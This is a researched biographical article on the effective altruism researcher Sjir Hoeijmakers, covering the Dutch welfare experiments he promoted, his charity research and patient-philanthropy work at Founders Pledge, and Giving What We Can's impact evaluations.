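# Sjir Hoeijmakers: career and work, from Dutch welfare experiments to Giving What We Can

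## Training as an econometrician and work on Dutch welfare experiments, to 2017

Sjir Hoeijmakers is a Dutch econometrician who has led the charity Giving What We Can since November 2024. Before that he was its director of research, and earlier a senior researcher at Founders Pledge, another organisation that advises donors. He also co-founded Effective Altruism Netherlands. According to his Giving What We Can staff biography, *Sjir Hoeijmakers*, he helped Dutch municipalities set up experiments with elements of a universal basic income before he took the research posts.

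Hoeijmakers has spent most of his career in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others, and acts on them. Much of the movement's attention goes to effective giving, which means donating where the evidence suggests each unit of money does the most good, on the view that charities differ widely in what they achieve with the same sum. Few donors can check this for themselves, so many rely on charity evaluators such as GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators, which research charities or funds and recommend some of them. These evaluators look at what a charity achieves with its money rather than the share it spends on overheads.

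The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill and the physician Bernadette Young founded Giving What We Can in Oxford in 2009. It began with 23 members and had more than 11,000 by 2026. Its main tool is the 10% Pledge, a public but not legally binding commitment to give at least 10% of income for life to highly effective charities. Hoeijmakers's first public work was on the Dutch welfare state and had little to do with donations.

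### Education and a crowdfunded income

According to an older staff page at Giving What We Can, he has a master's in operations research, cum laude, from Tilburg University. Operations research uses applied mathematics to find the best decision under constraints, such as how to divide a budget or schedule a workforce. He is probably also the S. Hoeijmakers who co-wrote *Greater flexibility in mechanism design through altruism* (Brokkelkamp, Hoeijmakers and Schäfer, 2022). Mechanism design, a neighbouring field, studies how to write rules, such as those of an auction, so that people do best by stating honestly what something is worth to them. The paper showed that when participants care partly about one another, the designer can keep them honest with smaller payments.

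Neither staff biography lists a paid job before his municipal work, and he was young enough when that work began that he may not have held one for any length of time. In April 2015, the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN) described him as a 24-year-old econometrician and a leading activist for basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. He had written a motion supporting it, was lecturing around the country and had begun helping with preparations in municipalities. To continue, he was seeking €1,000 a month through crowdfunding, which he presented as a modest basic income for himself.

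Some readers disliked the label "basic income". One, signing as Ben, commented under the article that donors were paying Hoeijmakers for doing something they valued, whereas nobody should have to justify receiving a basic income. Ben was nearly 40, struggled to make €1,000 a month and was not working for any cause, so he would have had nothing to offer donors. André replied that Hoeijmakers was not proposing crowdfunding as a model. He said Hoeijmakers wanted to work full time for a public policy that did not yet exist, and had to secure his own income some other way until it did. Ben agreed that the cause was good but still asked why anyone should blur the line between a basic income and a grant to an activist. Ben was surely right about the concept. André defended the fundraising, which Ben had not really attacked, but did not defend calling it a basic income.

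The arrangement lasted two years, according to BIEN's report of a talk Hoeijmakers gave in May 2017. Although he worked on the details of social security law, no biography lists a post in national or local government, and people who met him at the time described him as working outside it. Truthout's *Another Money Is Possible*, an article from the early phase of the campaign, says he "works independently", coordinating the municipalities at national level. Schouten, who interviewed him for the Green European Journal around the end of 2017, called him an "independent activist and lobbyist" for the experiments and described him as an adviser to municipalities and a go-between for researchers, local politicians and national parties.

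### What the municipalities wanted to test

The plans came out of a surge of public interest in basic income. In *Municipal Basic Income-related Experiments in the Netherlands*, a conference paper of October 2016, Hoeijmakers traced that interest to a long article by the journalist Rutger Bregman. Dutch media had barely touched the subject for ten to fifteen years, but after the article they suddenly covered it widely. Citizens, researchers, councillors and aldermen (the members of a municipality's executive) started drawing up trials. Some wanted to know whether a basic income could work. Others were worried about unemployment after the economic crisis, or thought the existing benefit was complicated, based on distrust and too punitive. Nearly every Dutch party was involved in some local plan.

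The existing benefit, bijstand, is the Dutch social assistance of last resort, which the national government sets and municipalities run. In 2016 it topped up a person's income to about €900 a month, or about €1,300 for a household of two. In return, claimants had to apply for jobs regularly and prove they had done so, accept nearly any job on offer, join the municipality's reintegration schemes and sometimes do unpaid work. The rules had been set out in a new law, the Participation Act, since 2015.

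Hoeijmakers described two changes common to all the plans. Municipalities would drop many of the conditions for people in the experimental groups, above all the duty to look for work. They would also let participants keep part of what they earned, so that income from a small job no longer reduced their benefit by the same amount. The plans otherwise varied. Wageningen was considering an additional group with more guidance, which would be supportive rather than domineering, and Eindhoven thought of assigning whole neighbourhoods at random so that researchers could detect effects on a community.

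To illustrate the second change, suppose a single claimant on €900 a month earns €200 in a month. If the municipality deducts all of it, the allowance falls to €700 and the claimant still ends up with €900. If the claimant keeps half, the total is €1,000. With a full basic income of €900, it would be €1,100 before any tax on the earnings. Before the trials, the law already let claimants keep 25% of their earnings, up to about €200 a month, for at most six months (de Boer, Bolhaar and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluatie experimenten Participatiewet*). Under that rule, the claimant in this example would have had €950 a month for six months and €900 after that.

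A state that paid everyone €900 and taxed all earnings at 50% would also leave this claimant with €1,000. Hoeijmakers could therefore describe the trials as tests of a negative income tax, in which the state tops up low incomes and gradually withdraws the top-up as earnings rise. He accepted that the trials fell short of a basic income in three ways. Only people already on welfare could take part. Participants would lose some of the allowance as they earned, and they might feel differently about money paid in this form even if the total was the same. The payment also went to households, not individuals.

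These limits were mostly legal. Municipalities had no power over income tax and could not pay the allowance person by person, but an article in the social security law permitted experiments of the narrower kind, and there was already a budget for benefits. Because the trials included no ordinary workers, they could not test the main objection to a basic income. An editorial in the economists' journal ESB, written as the cities were preparing their plans, made that objection, arguing that the policy redistributes income very inefficiently and would be unaffordable because people who received the payment on top of their wages would work less. By the time of his 2017 talk, Hoeijmakers preferred the phrase "experiments in the context of the Participation Act", though he warned that he would probably slip back into the shorter name.

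### The dispute with the ministry

Nineteen municipalities told the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment that they intended to run an experiment. Utrecht, Wageningen, Tilburg and Groningen were ready first and presented their plans in the autumn of 2015. That November, parliament passed a Green party motion to allow the experiments, with support from all parties except those on the right, according to BIEN's *Highlights from the first half of 2016*. The cities then had to wait for a decree from the responsible state secretary, Jetta Klijnsma of the Labour Party.

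On 30 September 2016 the ministry published a framework it had negotiated with the first four cities. Hoeijmakers thought it went against much of what the municipalities had set out to do. It required them, for instance, to add an experimental group facing stricter conditions instead of looser ones. Researchers at the four universities involved wrote to parliament that the restrictions made a scientifically valid experiment impossible. On 25 October eleven aldermen sent the ministry an open letter and attached an alternative annex that Hoeijmakers had drafted, although he had no official standing.

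The text seems to have had little effect on the ministry. The decree took effect on 1 April 2017, and the terms Schouten reported later that year were strict. A trial could last at most two years. Participants freed from the duty to seek work still had to show some effort or risk exclusion. Those allowed to keep earnings could keep at most €199 a month, and each city had to include a group with intensified counselling. Hoeijmakers blamed the cabinet, particularly the conservative-liberal VVD, for adding these terms "quite politically" when a majority in parliament had asked for ambitious experiments. April Ranshuijsen, who led the Green Left in Nijmegen and had worked on the plans from the start, thought very little remained of the original idea.

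Because of the cap, the incentive was only to take a small job. A participant who kept half of each extra euro reached the cap at earnings of about €400 a month, and beyond that again lost a euro of benefit for every further euro earned.

In May 2017 Hoeijmakers counted 45 municipalities that were considering some kind of experiment. Seven had applied, eight were thinking of applying and thirty were looking at alternatives. He expected about ten to start, although the rules allowed up to 25. In the end only six ran trials under the decree: Deventer, Groningen, Nijmegen, Tilburg, Utrecht and Wageningen. Amsterdam prepared a trial without the ministry's approval. Its council refused to adopt a rule requiring claimants to do something in return for their benefit. The ministry had made adopting the rule a condition of taking part, even though municipalities could then choose not to enforce it.

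Hoeijmakers told Schouten that the experiments were "limited, but not useless", and he regretted how defensively the Dutch scheme had been drawn up compared with those in Finland and Ontario. He said that by then he was not for or against a basic income at all costs. He thought that nobody knew which versions would work and which would backfire, and that experiments could bring together people divided by the argument over principle. This position was more guarded than the one BIEN had presented two and a half years earlier, and closer to a researcher's than an activist's, though in his talk that May he had still told municipalities to press on with their basic income projects.

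### What the trials found

The trials ran from October 2017 to the end of 2019. Each city randomly assigned claimants to a control group, which stayed under the usual rules, or to one or more new treatments. The three basic treatments were exemption from the duty to seek work, more intensive guidance, and the right to keep more earnings, usually 50% instead of 25% and for the whole trial instead of six months. Some cities combined these treatments. De Boer and colleagues evaluated all six trials for the CPB, the Dutch government's economic policy bureau, using administrative data on who moved into paid work.

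| City | Participants | Treatment groups | Problem in reading the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deventer | 364 | Two with exemption and earnings, one with guidance and earnings | |
| Groningen | 890 | Exemption; guidance; earnings; free choice of the three | Control group behaved differently from people the city never invited |
| Nijmegen | 304 | Exemption and earnings; guidance and earnings | Groups already differed before the start |
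| Tilburg | 780 | Exemption and earnings; guidance; guidance and earnings | Groups already differed before the start |
| Utrecht | 710 | Exemption; guidance; earnings | |
| Wageningen | 410 | Exemption; guidance; earnings | |

Exempting people from their obligations had no statistically significant effect on the move into work in any city. Neither of the other treatments raised the number who left bijstand entirely for work. The only clear gains were in part-time work in Utrecht, where after 16 months 20% of the group with extra guidance and 19% of the group with the earnings rule worked more than 12 hours a week, against 12% of the control group. De Boer and colleagues add that, given the cap, it would not be surprising if the earnings rule did little to help people leave bijstand entirely.

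If Utrecht's four groups were about equal in size, each had fewer than 180 members, and the gain from guidance is roughly 35 people in part-time work instead of 21. The conclusion would have changed if a few people had made different decisions. The guidance result is also awkward for critics of the decree, because the ministry had insisted on, among other things, a group with more intensive counselling.

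The universities that had followed the trials locally also studied outcomes other than employment. The municipalities had said in their applications that self-reliance, well-being and health mattered to them at least as much as work, so Sanders, Betko and colleagues (2020) surveyed participants on these for *Experimenten Participatiewet*. (Their participant counts differ from the CPB's in some cities; for Deventer they give 695.) They had expected clearer benefits here than on employment, but mostly did not find them. The effects on social trust, for example, were generally positive but small, and only the guidance group in Groningen showed a significant effect. The researchers suggest that two years may be too short for such outcomes to change, and that a uniform treatment may have helped some claimants and harmed others, leaving an average effect near zero.

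In *De bijstand kan beter* (2020), an article for the economics site Me Judice, the same researchers interpreted the many null results. They argued that if obligations and the threat of cuts pushed people into work, removing them should have produced worse results in every city, and it did not. They concluded that the trials gave no evidence for compulsion, and that giving municipalities more freedom would not significantly reduce the number of people moving into work.

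The first half of this seems sound to me, but the second is overstated. The groups were so small that a modest harm from dropping the obligations could easily have gone unnoticed. The CPB team also suspected that the exemption changed little in practice for some participants. If so, the trials hardly tested compulsion.

Some of the imprecision was avoidable. De Boer and colleagues advised future experimenters to test fewer measures at once and to keep them as similar as possible between cities. Hoeijmakers had made much the same point before the trials began. In his May 2017 talk, he said that a national government should align the experiments with one another and provide scientific coordination, and that the Dutch government was doing neither.

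Better evidence on one of the measures, wider earnings exemptions, came later. *Incentivizing social assistance recipients* compares changes in outcomes for people under wider exemptions in Amsterdam and Rotterdam between 2020 and 2023 with changes for others. The share of recipients in work rose by about 16%, hours by about 17% and earnings by about 19%. This fits the Utrecht result and makes it seem less likely to have been due to chance. There is no comparable support for removing conditions, the other half of the original plan.

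*Basic Income Experiments in the Netherlands?* (2019) judged that legal limits on the trials' designs kept them from showing what would happen if an unconditional scheme replaced the conditional one, though they were useful as a guide to future trials. Those limits may also have made the trials politically possible. *Between left and right* suggests that worries about redistribution blocked a full basic income, while experiments could win support as a form of social investment, meaning spending on people's capacity to take part in work and society.

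The trials were slow to affect policy. In *A struggle for framing and interpretation*, Roosma (2022) points out that the national government judged them only by whether participants moved into work, and that the first results disappointed those who had hoped for fundamental reform. The Participation Act did not change at first, but a later coalition agreement proposed a change to it related to the trials' outcomes. Some party manifestos went further, towards a universal basic income. Roosma considers this a long-run success for advocates of a different approach.

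## Effective Altruism Netherlands and research at Founders Pledge, to 2022

Hoeijmakers discovered effective altruism in 2015, the year he was raising money to work on the municipal experiments. He had finished his studies wanting a career that did some good, but he did not know which career to choose. By his account, at some point he typed "how can I make the world a happier place?" into Google and found a TED talk by the philosopher Peter Singer. He told Singer in *New Podcast Release* that he watched the talk in 2015. He was astonished that a small percentage of his income could save a life every year.

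He began with a Trial Pledge, a commitment to give a chosen share of income for a limited time. He pledged 5% for six months, which would have totalled €300 on the €1,000 a month he was trying to crowdfund. He also co-founded Effective Altruism Netherlands, a foundation that organised lectures and workshops and started its own projects, and was its director by March 2018.

### A letter on development aid

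That month the Dutch government was consulting the public on its new policy for foreign trade and development. Effectief Altruïsme Nederland (2018), as the foundation is called in Dutch, sent the responsible minister, Sigrid Kaag, a letter signed by Hoeijmakers. The foundation asked the ministry to give more weight to cost-effectiveness, the good done per euro, when choosing both strategies against poverty and projects to carry them out. It favoured cash transfers, voluntary family planning, work against maternal and child deaths, and clean water and sanitation, and warned that researchers increasingly disputed the value of microfinance. It also said that some projects achieved at least a hundred times as much as others.

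The foundation argued that the ministry should use existing research on cost-effectiveness and pay for new studies where there was too little. Much of the aid was given as subsidies to civil society organisations, and the foundation wanted the scientific case for a project to count for more in deciding which organisations received them.

It offered the ministry three tests: how many people the problem harms, how many people already work on it, and how much good an extra euro would do. The tests came from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which uses them for cause prioritisation, the comparison of whole problem areas to decide where more resources would do the most good. They are less suited to the purpose in the letter, which was to judge whether a particular intervention is cost-effective. A project can address a large and neglected problem and still be useless, and the question about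 the extra euro only restates what the ministry needed to find out. An official choosing between two malaria proposals would need an estimate of what each achieves for its cost, and some idea of how reliable that estimate is. Hoeijmakers spent the next few years producing estimates of this kind.

### Charity research for entrepreneurs

He did so at Founders Pledge, a London organisation that helps entrepreneurs give. Members commit to donating part of what they personally receive when they sell their company, or part of their current wealth if they have already cashed out. By October 2026 Founders Pledge counted more than 2,300 members, $13.6 billion in pledges and $2 billion moved to charities. Some gap between pledges and donations is inevitable, because founders may wait years to sell their shares, if they can sell them at all. Hoeijmakers probably joined between March 2018, when he signed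 the letter to Kaag, and the publication of his first large report there in 2019.

In that report, the *Women's empowerment cause area report* (2019), Hoeijmakers looked for the charities that improve the lives of women and girls most cost-effectively. He kept to low- and middle-income countries and divided the field into twelve parts. A review of the literature and interviews with twenty experts yielded eleven promising interventions. The researchers then cut a list of 163 charities to 15, using the research on interventions and a quick check of each organisation, and compared those 15 in more detail. Founders Pledge's *Women's empowerment report* (2019), a summary of the work, gives these figures for the four that stood out:

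| Charity | Programme | Best estimate of cost | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongMinds | Group therapy for women with depression in Uganda | $248 to prevent the equivalent of a year of severe depression | $200–299 |
| Bandhan | An asset, savings account, training and mentoring for very poor women in India | $62 to double a participant's consumption for a year | $41–134 |
| Village Enterprise | Business training, seed money and mentoring in sub-Saharan Africa | $250 to double a participant's consumption for a year | $157–367 |
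| No Means No Worldwide | Courses for girls and boys to prevent sexual assault | $62 to prevent one assault | $9–757 |

Only the estimates for Bandhan and Village Enterprise use the same unit, so a donor choosing between therapy and business training still has to decide how much a year without depression is worth. Bandhan appears to cost about a quarter as much as Village Enterprise for the same benefit. Before adjustment for local prices, a dollar given to Village Enterprise raised consumption by an estimated $0.99, about as much as giving the dollar directly to recipients might have, while a dollar given to Bandhan raised it by an estimated $1.77. Founders Pledge recommended No Means No Worldwide provisionally and was prepared to drop the charity if an independent evaluation, then under review, showed poor results.

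Hoeijmakers next worked with a colleague, Aidan Goth, on subjective well-being, meaning how happy and satisfied with their lives people say they are. Extra income raises it less as people get richer. For example, going from $1,000 to $2,000 a year has about the same effect as going from $32,000 to $64,000. Goth and Hoeijmakers therefore assessed Action for Happiness, a charity in Britain that tries to make people happier directly, in *Charity Recommendation Report* (2020). The charity's volunteers lead an eight-week course of group discussions about what matters in life.

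A randomised trial with 146 people had found that the course raised happiness by 0.596 standard deviations compared with a waiting list. Goth and Hoeijmakers thought this estimate was far too high. One of the trial's authors had co-founded the charity, unusually few participants dropped out, and biological markers such as cortisol hardly changed. About 40% of social psychology studies also fail to replicate. They used a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a prior expectation and revises it according to the strength of the direct evidence. Based on results from similar programmes, they expected an effect of about 0.1. After combining this with the trial result and applying a 33% discount for the trial's weaknesses, they settled on 0.174, or about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 10.

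Their best guess was that it cost $197 to raise one person's happiness by a point for a year, though the figure could be anywhere from $10 to $2,325. They recommended giving the charity the £1 million it wanted over three years to grow from about 2,200 participants a year to 10,200. After that, the charity expected to support itself, largely through participants' voluntary donations.

Goth and Hoeijmakers calculated that Action for Happiness spent $1,823 to prevent a year of severe depression. The older method, which Founders Pledge had used for StrongMinds, gave a figure of $245, almost the same as StrongMinds's $248. The first figure was more than seven times as high because it used more sceptical assumptions, which nobody had yet applied to StrongMinds. Goth and Hoeijmakers acknowledged that StrongMinds's effects were probably smaller than reported too.

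### Giving now or giving later

In *Investing to give* (2020), Hoeijmakers examined whether donors should give now or invest the money and give later, when it may do more good. The second approach is called patient philanthropy. Benjamin Franklin tried it in his will, leaving £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for 200 years. By 1990 Boston had about $5 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million, so how each city managed the money evidently mattered a good deal.

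Hoeijmakers compared giving now with giving in ten years by multiplying three factors:

impact of waiting ÷ impact of giving now = financial returns × persistence × change in cost-effectiveness

Financial returns favour waiting. Persistence covers the risk that the money is lost, for instance through legal seizure or a catastrophe, and the risk that whoever controls it later has different values and spends it less usefully. Cost-effectiveness can rise as researchers find better opportunities, or fall as other donors fund the good ones or problems become harder to fix.

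To illustrate with invented rates, suppose investments return 5% a year after inflation, the yearly risk of losing the money is 1%, and giving opportunities get 3% worse each year. Over ten years the factors are 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63, 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 and 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74. Their product is about 1.09, so waiting does about 9% more good than giving now. If opportunities worsen by 5% a year, the product is about 0.88 and the donor should give now. The break-even rate is about 3.8%, so a small disagreement about how fast opportunities worsen can reverse the advice. If learning instead makes opportunities 3% better each year, waiting nearly doubles the impact.

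Hoeijmakers used ranges instead of fixed rates, taking most of them from historical data and surveys of experts. Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020), a summary of his findings, uses the example of an imaginary member called Mary, who has $1 million and cares about people equally whenever they live. The model gave her a 70% chance of doing more good by waiting ten years. On average she would do nine times as much good, with a 90% interval from 0.1 to nearly 40 times.

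The average is so high because of a few very good outcomes. If, again only as an illustration, there were a 30% chance of halving the impact, a 50% chance of doubling it and a 20% chance of multiplying it by 39, the average would also be about nine. Nearly all of that would come from the last possibility. In Hoeijmakers's model, the large gains came mainly from learning. Many of the experts he surveyed saw a meaningful chance that, within ten years, research would uncover opportunities more than ten times as cost-effective as those available in 2020. But the experts disagreed, and Hoeijmakers warned of weaknesses in the survey. The 70% seems to me the safer number because it depends mostly on ordinary investment returns.

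Waiting looked less attractive for nearer-term aims. For helping people alive today, the average ratio was 2.1 and the chance that waiting would be better was 50%, partly because researchers had already studied global health and poverty for much longer. For reducing animal suffering, the figures were 4.2 and 60%.

The model leaves out two arguments for waiting. Donations cannot be taken back, so a donor who invests instead can "watch then pounce", holding the money until an unusually good opportunity appears. Most people also prefer benefits sooner, so a patient donor can earn a return by letting others spend first.

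Despite the ninefold average, Hoeijmakers was not confident that waiting was better, and advised members only to consider it for part of their giving. He limited the advice to individual donors with less than about $100 million, since larger sums would change how much good giving there was in a particular year.

He had left out one important alternative, which he called investment-like giving. This meant paying now for something that would make more money or people available for the best opportunities later, such as persuading others to invest for charity. Several readers of *Investing to give*, the version he posted online, thought the case for waiting was weakest against this kind of giving. One asked why donors shouldn't pay researchers to make discoveries sooner if those discoveries were going to be so valuable. Hoeijmakers called this a good question, and the report already acknowledged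 that such giving might match or beat an investment fund. Another reader argued that the benefits of helping poor people now also compound, through everything those people go on to do. Hoeijmakers replied that the model included most effects of that kind, and that they differed from investment because nobody redirects the gains to the best opportunity available later. The reader doubted that anyone could measure these effects well enough to make the comparison.

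### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge had commissioned the work partly to decide whether to set up a fund for donors who wanted to wait. Hoeijmakers led the fund's creation and, after almost two years of preparation, introduced it in October 2021 in *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*. It started with $1 million from its first supporters. Its purpose is to safeguard and improve the long-term future, above all by reducing the risk of catastrophes that could end it.

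Donations go into a low-cost global share index fund and stay there until an extraordinary need or opportunity arises, which could take decades or centuries. Until then, the fund gives away less than 1% of its money a year, to stay in practice at making grants. Founders Pledge pays the running costs. Since the fund began, Hoeijmakers has been on the five-person management committee that decides on grants, alongside the economists Eva Vivalt and Philip Trammell, the investor Luke Ding and the grantmaker Max Daniel. Trammell's research on the timing of philanthropy inspired the project.

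The fund is a special trust inside Founders Pledge's British charity. In his report, Hoeijmakers had proposed two safeguards, a legal duty to spend the money on charity, which would limit changes of values, and legal separation from Founders Pledge, which would protect the fund if the organisation failed. The fund does not yet have that separation. It is to become an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then. Hoeijmakers explained that $100 million would be more than the Founders Pledge board would want to be responsible for. At $10 million the fund can also start to choose investments more actively, because, he said, private equity becomes practical at about that size.

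The fund is a long way from either figure. In *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024), Founders Pledge valued it at about $2.6 million and hoped to reach $10 million within a couple of years. In November 2026, the total on Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page was $3.25 million. Investment growth alone is very unlikely to triple that by October 2031, so independence on schedule depends on new donors. The fund's four grants up to 2025 total about $12,000. According to its own *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page, Giving What We Can still accepts donations for the fund but no longer recommends it, because Giving What We Can now relies only on evaluators it has examined and approved.

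An early criticism of the fund centred on its size. Rojc (2021), in *A New Fund Wants to Embrace "Patient Philanthropy"*, called it superfluous because foundations and wealthy donors already had trillions invested and had lacked the will to spend it in emergencies such as COVID. Even $100 million left to grow for decades, he argued, would be small beside what today's billionaires could give on a whim. He is right about the scale, since $3.25 million growing at 5% a year after inflation would take a century to reach about $430 million. But if the problem is that owners of large fortunes will not spend them when it matters, a fund whose managers have promised to do so has some merit, although nothing obliges them to recognise the moment when it comes.

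Rojc also objected to holding money back during a crisis, and to choosing investments for their returns while ignoring the harm the companies might do. Hoeijmakers had considered the effects of investing itself and judged them too small to change the balance. His own figures partly support Rojc on urgent needs, since for people alive today waiting has no better than an even chance of doing more good than giving now, even though its average result is higher. Rojc suggested that the fund commit itself to one threat so that its managers could build expertise, but this would give up much of the flexibility that made waiting attractive.

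Advances in AI have since made the timing more urgent. Founders Pledge acknowledged in 2024 that experts expected advanced AI sooner than before and that some donors were reconsidering patient philanthropy. If the danger is greatest in the next few years, there is little time left to reduce it, and money saved for later may be worth very little. Founders Pledge advised these donors to split their giving between the patient fund and more immediate work, such as its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which spends now on similar dangers. That is reasonable advice for a donor who is unsure, but it doesn't explain what would justify spending from the patient fund itself. The patient fund's yearly grant in 2025 was $5,393, around 0.2% of the fund, and went to METR, an organisation that measures how fast AI capabilities are advancing.

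### Giving multipliers

Donors can also increase their impact by funding organisations that raise money for effective charities. Hoeijmakers developed much of the method Founders Pledge uses to assess these organisations, as *Giving Multipliers* (Flynn-Do, 2022) acknowledges. A giving multiplier is the estimated value of the donations to effective charities that an organisation caused, divided by its running costs. This excludes money that donors would have given to such charities anyway.

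In Flynn-Do's example, an organisation spends $10 and causes $100 in donations, a gross multiplier of 10. Seven of its ten employees have taken the 10% Pledge, which the method treats as a sign that they would otherwise have done something valuable with their time. It values that lost opportunity at twice their salary, so the gross multiplier is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 + 0.7 × 2), or about 0.42. The donations also vary in quality. Of the $100, $30 goes to charities that count in full, $50 to charities that count for half and $20 to charities that count for a tenth, for a total of $57 and a factor of 0.57. Together, the two adjustments reduce the multiplier from 10 to about 2.4.

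Flynn-Do warns that such estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. They are especially hard to make for organisations that collect pledges, because most of the money arrives later. The method counts five years of donations from each year's new pledgers, a limit Flynn-Do calls "somewhat arbitrary". The framework came out in August 2022, the month Hoeijmakers moved to Giving What We Can, one of the organisations it was designed to assess.

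## Research director at Giving What We Can: measuring its impact and assessing charity evaluators

Hoeijmakers joined Giving What We Can as director of research in August 2022. The organisation credits him with setting up its work on estimating how much money it moves to effective charities for each dollar it spends, and on examining the charity evaluators whose recommendations it passes on to donors. He headed the research team when it published its first impact evaluation, in March 2023, and its first reviews of evaluators later that year. His colleague Aidan Whitfield wrote one of the second set of reviews, published in November 2024, the month Hoeijmakers became chief executive. Whitfield has written both impact evaluations published since.

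### How the multiplier works

At Founders Pledge, Hoeijmakers had helped develop a way to assess fundraising organisations from outside. Now he had Giving What We Can's own records and could survey its donors. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, kept the structure of the first evaluation:

giving multiplier = (value from pledges + value from other donations − value staff would have produced elsewhere) ÷ running costs

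Whitfield estimated the value from pledges in two ways and averaged the results. One method starts with what all pledgers gave during the period. Whitfield excluded four people who gave more than $1 million a year on average, because a survey found no evidence that Giving What We Can influenced donors of that size. The other pledgers recorded $66.7 million in donations in 2023 and 2024, and Whitfield added 14% for donations that pledgers made but did not record. About 77% of the money went to charities or funds that Giving What We Can counts as highly effective. From surveys of pledgers, Whitfield estimated that 33% of the donations would not have happened without the organisation. After these adjustments, the estimate is $19.3 million.

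The other way counts what new pledgers will probably give before they retire. Pledgers who record donations give an average of $8,491 a year, but only 59% record any in their first year. Whitfield modelled that share as falling to 44% in the second year and 36% in the third, then levelling off at 28%. Over 35 years, each pledge brings in about $88,000 in recorded donations, or $100,000 with unrecorded ones. Whitfield discounted later donations by 3.5% a year, on the view that money is probably worth more to charities now, which lowers the total to $61,000. The same adjustments for quality and influence reduce it to about $15,400. The number of 10% Pledges rose by 1,347 over the two years, which adds $20.8 million, and Trial Pledges add $0.8 million.

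The average of the two results is $20.4 million. Donors without a pledge added $7.0 million, after Whitfield left out everyone who had given $140,000 or more in a year. Running costs were $3.9 million. Whitfield assumed that staff would otherwise have earned twice as much and given half of it away, so the donations they would have made also come to $3.9 million. The multiplier is therefore (20.4 + 7.0 − 3.9) ÷ 3.9, or about 6.

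Flynn-Do's method at Founders Pledge in effect adds the staff's lost opportunities to the costs instead of subtracting them from the benefits. His method would have given a multiplier of 3.5. Both methods always give the same result on whether an organisation breaks even, but donors comparing multipliers from different organisations need to know which method each one used.

The result also depends heavily on the 33%, which is based on what people believe they would have done if they had never come across Giving What We Can. If they overstate its influence by a factor of two, the multiplier is about 2.5. When Whitfield chose a pessimistic value for every input, the multiplier fell to 0.9. According to Giving What We Can's *Our impact*, anything below 1 would mean funders could do more good by giving to effective charities directly. Whitfield thinks it very unlikely that every input is that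 bad. But the same exercise for 2020–2022 produced a multiplier of 9, so the case for funding the organisation now depends much more on its best guesses being roughly right.

### Why it fell from 30 to 6

The figures for the three periods come from Giving What We Can's *2020–2022 impact evaluation* (2023), Whitfield's report and Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*.

| | 2020–2022 | 2023–2024 | 2025 |
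|---|---|---|---|
| Giving multiplier | 30 | 6 | 7 |
| Total value for effective charities | $62 million | $24 million | $16 million |
| Value per year | $21 million | $12 million | $16 million |
| Cost per year | $0.8 million | $2.0 million | $2.3 million |
| Value of a new 10% Pledge | $22,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Value of a new Trial Pledge | $2,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |

Most of the fall was due to higher costs. Annual costs were about 2.5 times higher in 2023–2024, partly because the team had grown and partly because of the one-off expense of separating from Effective Ventures, the parent organisation. Whitfield calculates that the multiplier would have been about 17 if costs had stayed at the earlier level. The number of new 10% Pledges also fell, from about 1,200 a year to 700. Whitfield attributes this partly to slower growth in effective altruism as a whole and partly to Giving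 What We Can not concentrating on pledges until early 2024.

Some of the fall comes from stricter counting. Whitfield excluded about $20 million in donations from large donors without a pledge, compared with about $5 million in the first evaluation, and put a lower value on each pledge. The figure of 30 was somewhat too high by these standards. Even so, the organisation was spending far more each year than before and probably causing fewer donations.

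The lower estimate of a pledge's value reverses one of the first evaluation's most surprising findings, that the average pledger's recorded donations rose over time. Hoeijmakers's team had found that those who kept giving gave enough extra to make up for those who stopped, but was not confident that this would last. In 2024 the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which studies cause prioritisation and advises donors, published an external evaluation of Giving What We Can. In it, *GWWC's Giving Multiplier*, Tan (2024) compared pledgers who had signed at the same time and found a rise of only $35 a year, which could easily have been chance. With more data, Whitfield found that average donations fall. Only about 30% of pledgers still record donations five years after they start. Some of the others may be giving without recording it, but surveys found little sign that most are.

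In 2025 the number of new 10% Pledges grew by 24% and new Trial Pledges by 43%. Pledgers were dropping out faster than Whitfield had estimated, but those who stayed were giving more over time, so the value of a pledge hardly changed. The value of a Trial Pledge more than doubled because people who start with one and then take the 10% Pledge, as Hoeijmakers did, are much more likely to keep giving.

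### What an extra dollar achieves

All three multipliers are averages, but a donor deciding whether to fund Giving What We Can needs to know how much an extra dollar would add to donations. An organisation that spends $2.3 million and causes $16 million in donations has an average multiplier of about 7, even if the last $100,000 it spent caused only $100,000 in donations. According to the first evaluation, the multiplier on extra funding would be considerably lower than 30.

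Tan estimated those returns for 2025 at 13, corrected from 14 after an error. By May 2025 the figure in CEARCH's spreadsheet was 10. Tan assumed that the first tenth of the budget produces 10 units of impact, the next tenth 9, and so on down to 1, for a total of 55. Since Giving What We Can could usually count on 70% of its budget, new donations would pay for the last three tenths, which produce 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 units, or 11% of the total. Tan called the method "definitely not scientific" but was reassured that the result roughly matched Hoeijmakers's own guess of 10%.

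On this assumption, a dollar in the last part of the budget does a little over a third as much as the average dollar, so a marginal multiplier of 13 implies an average of about 36. That is five times what Giving What We Can later reported for 2025. Tan looked only at money spent on promoting pledges, which probably explains part of the gap. According to a commenter, Nuño Sempere, CEARCH also assumed that half of the donations would not have happened otherwise, which explains another part. Sempere thought this was the key number and, using a range for it, put the multiplier between 0.2 and 30. Tan's range was 0 to 100.

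The timing of donations matters too. One reader calculated that a discount rate of about 10% would reduce Tan's original figure from 14 to 8. Another pointed out that people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe soon might care only about money that arrives in the next one to five years.

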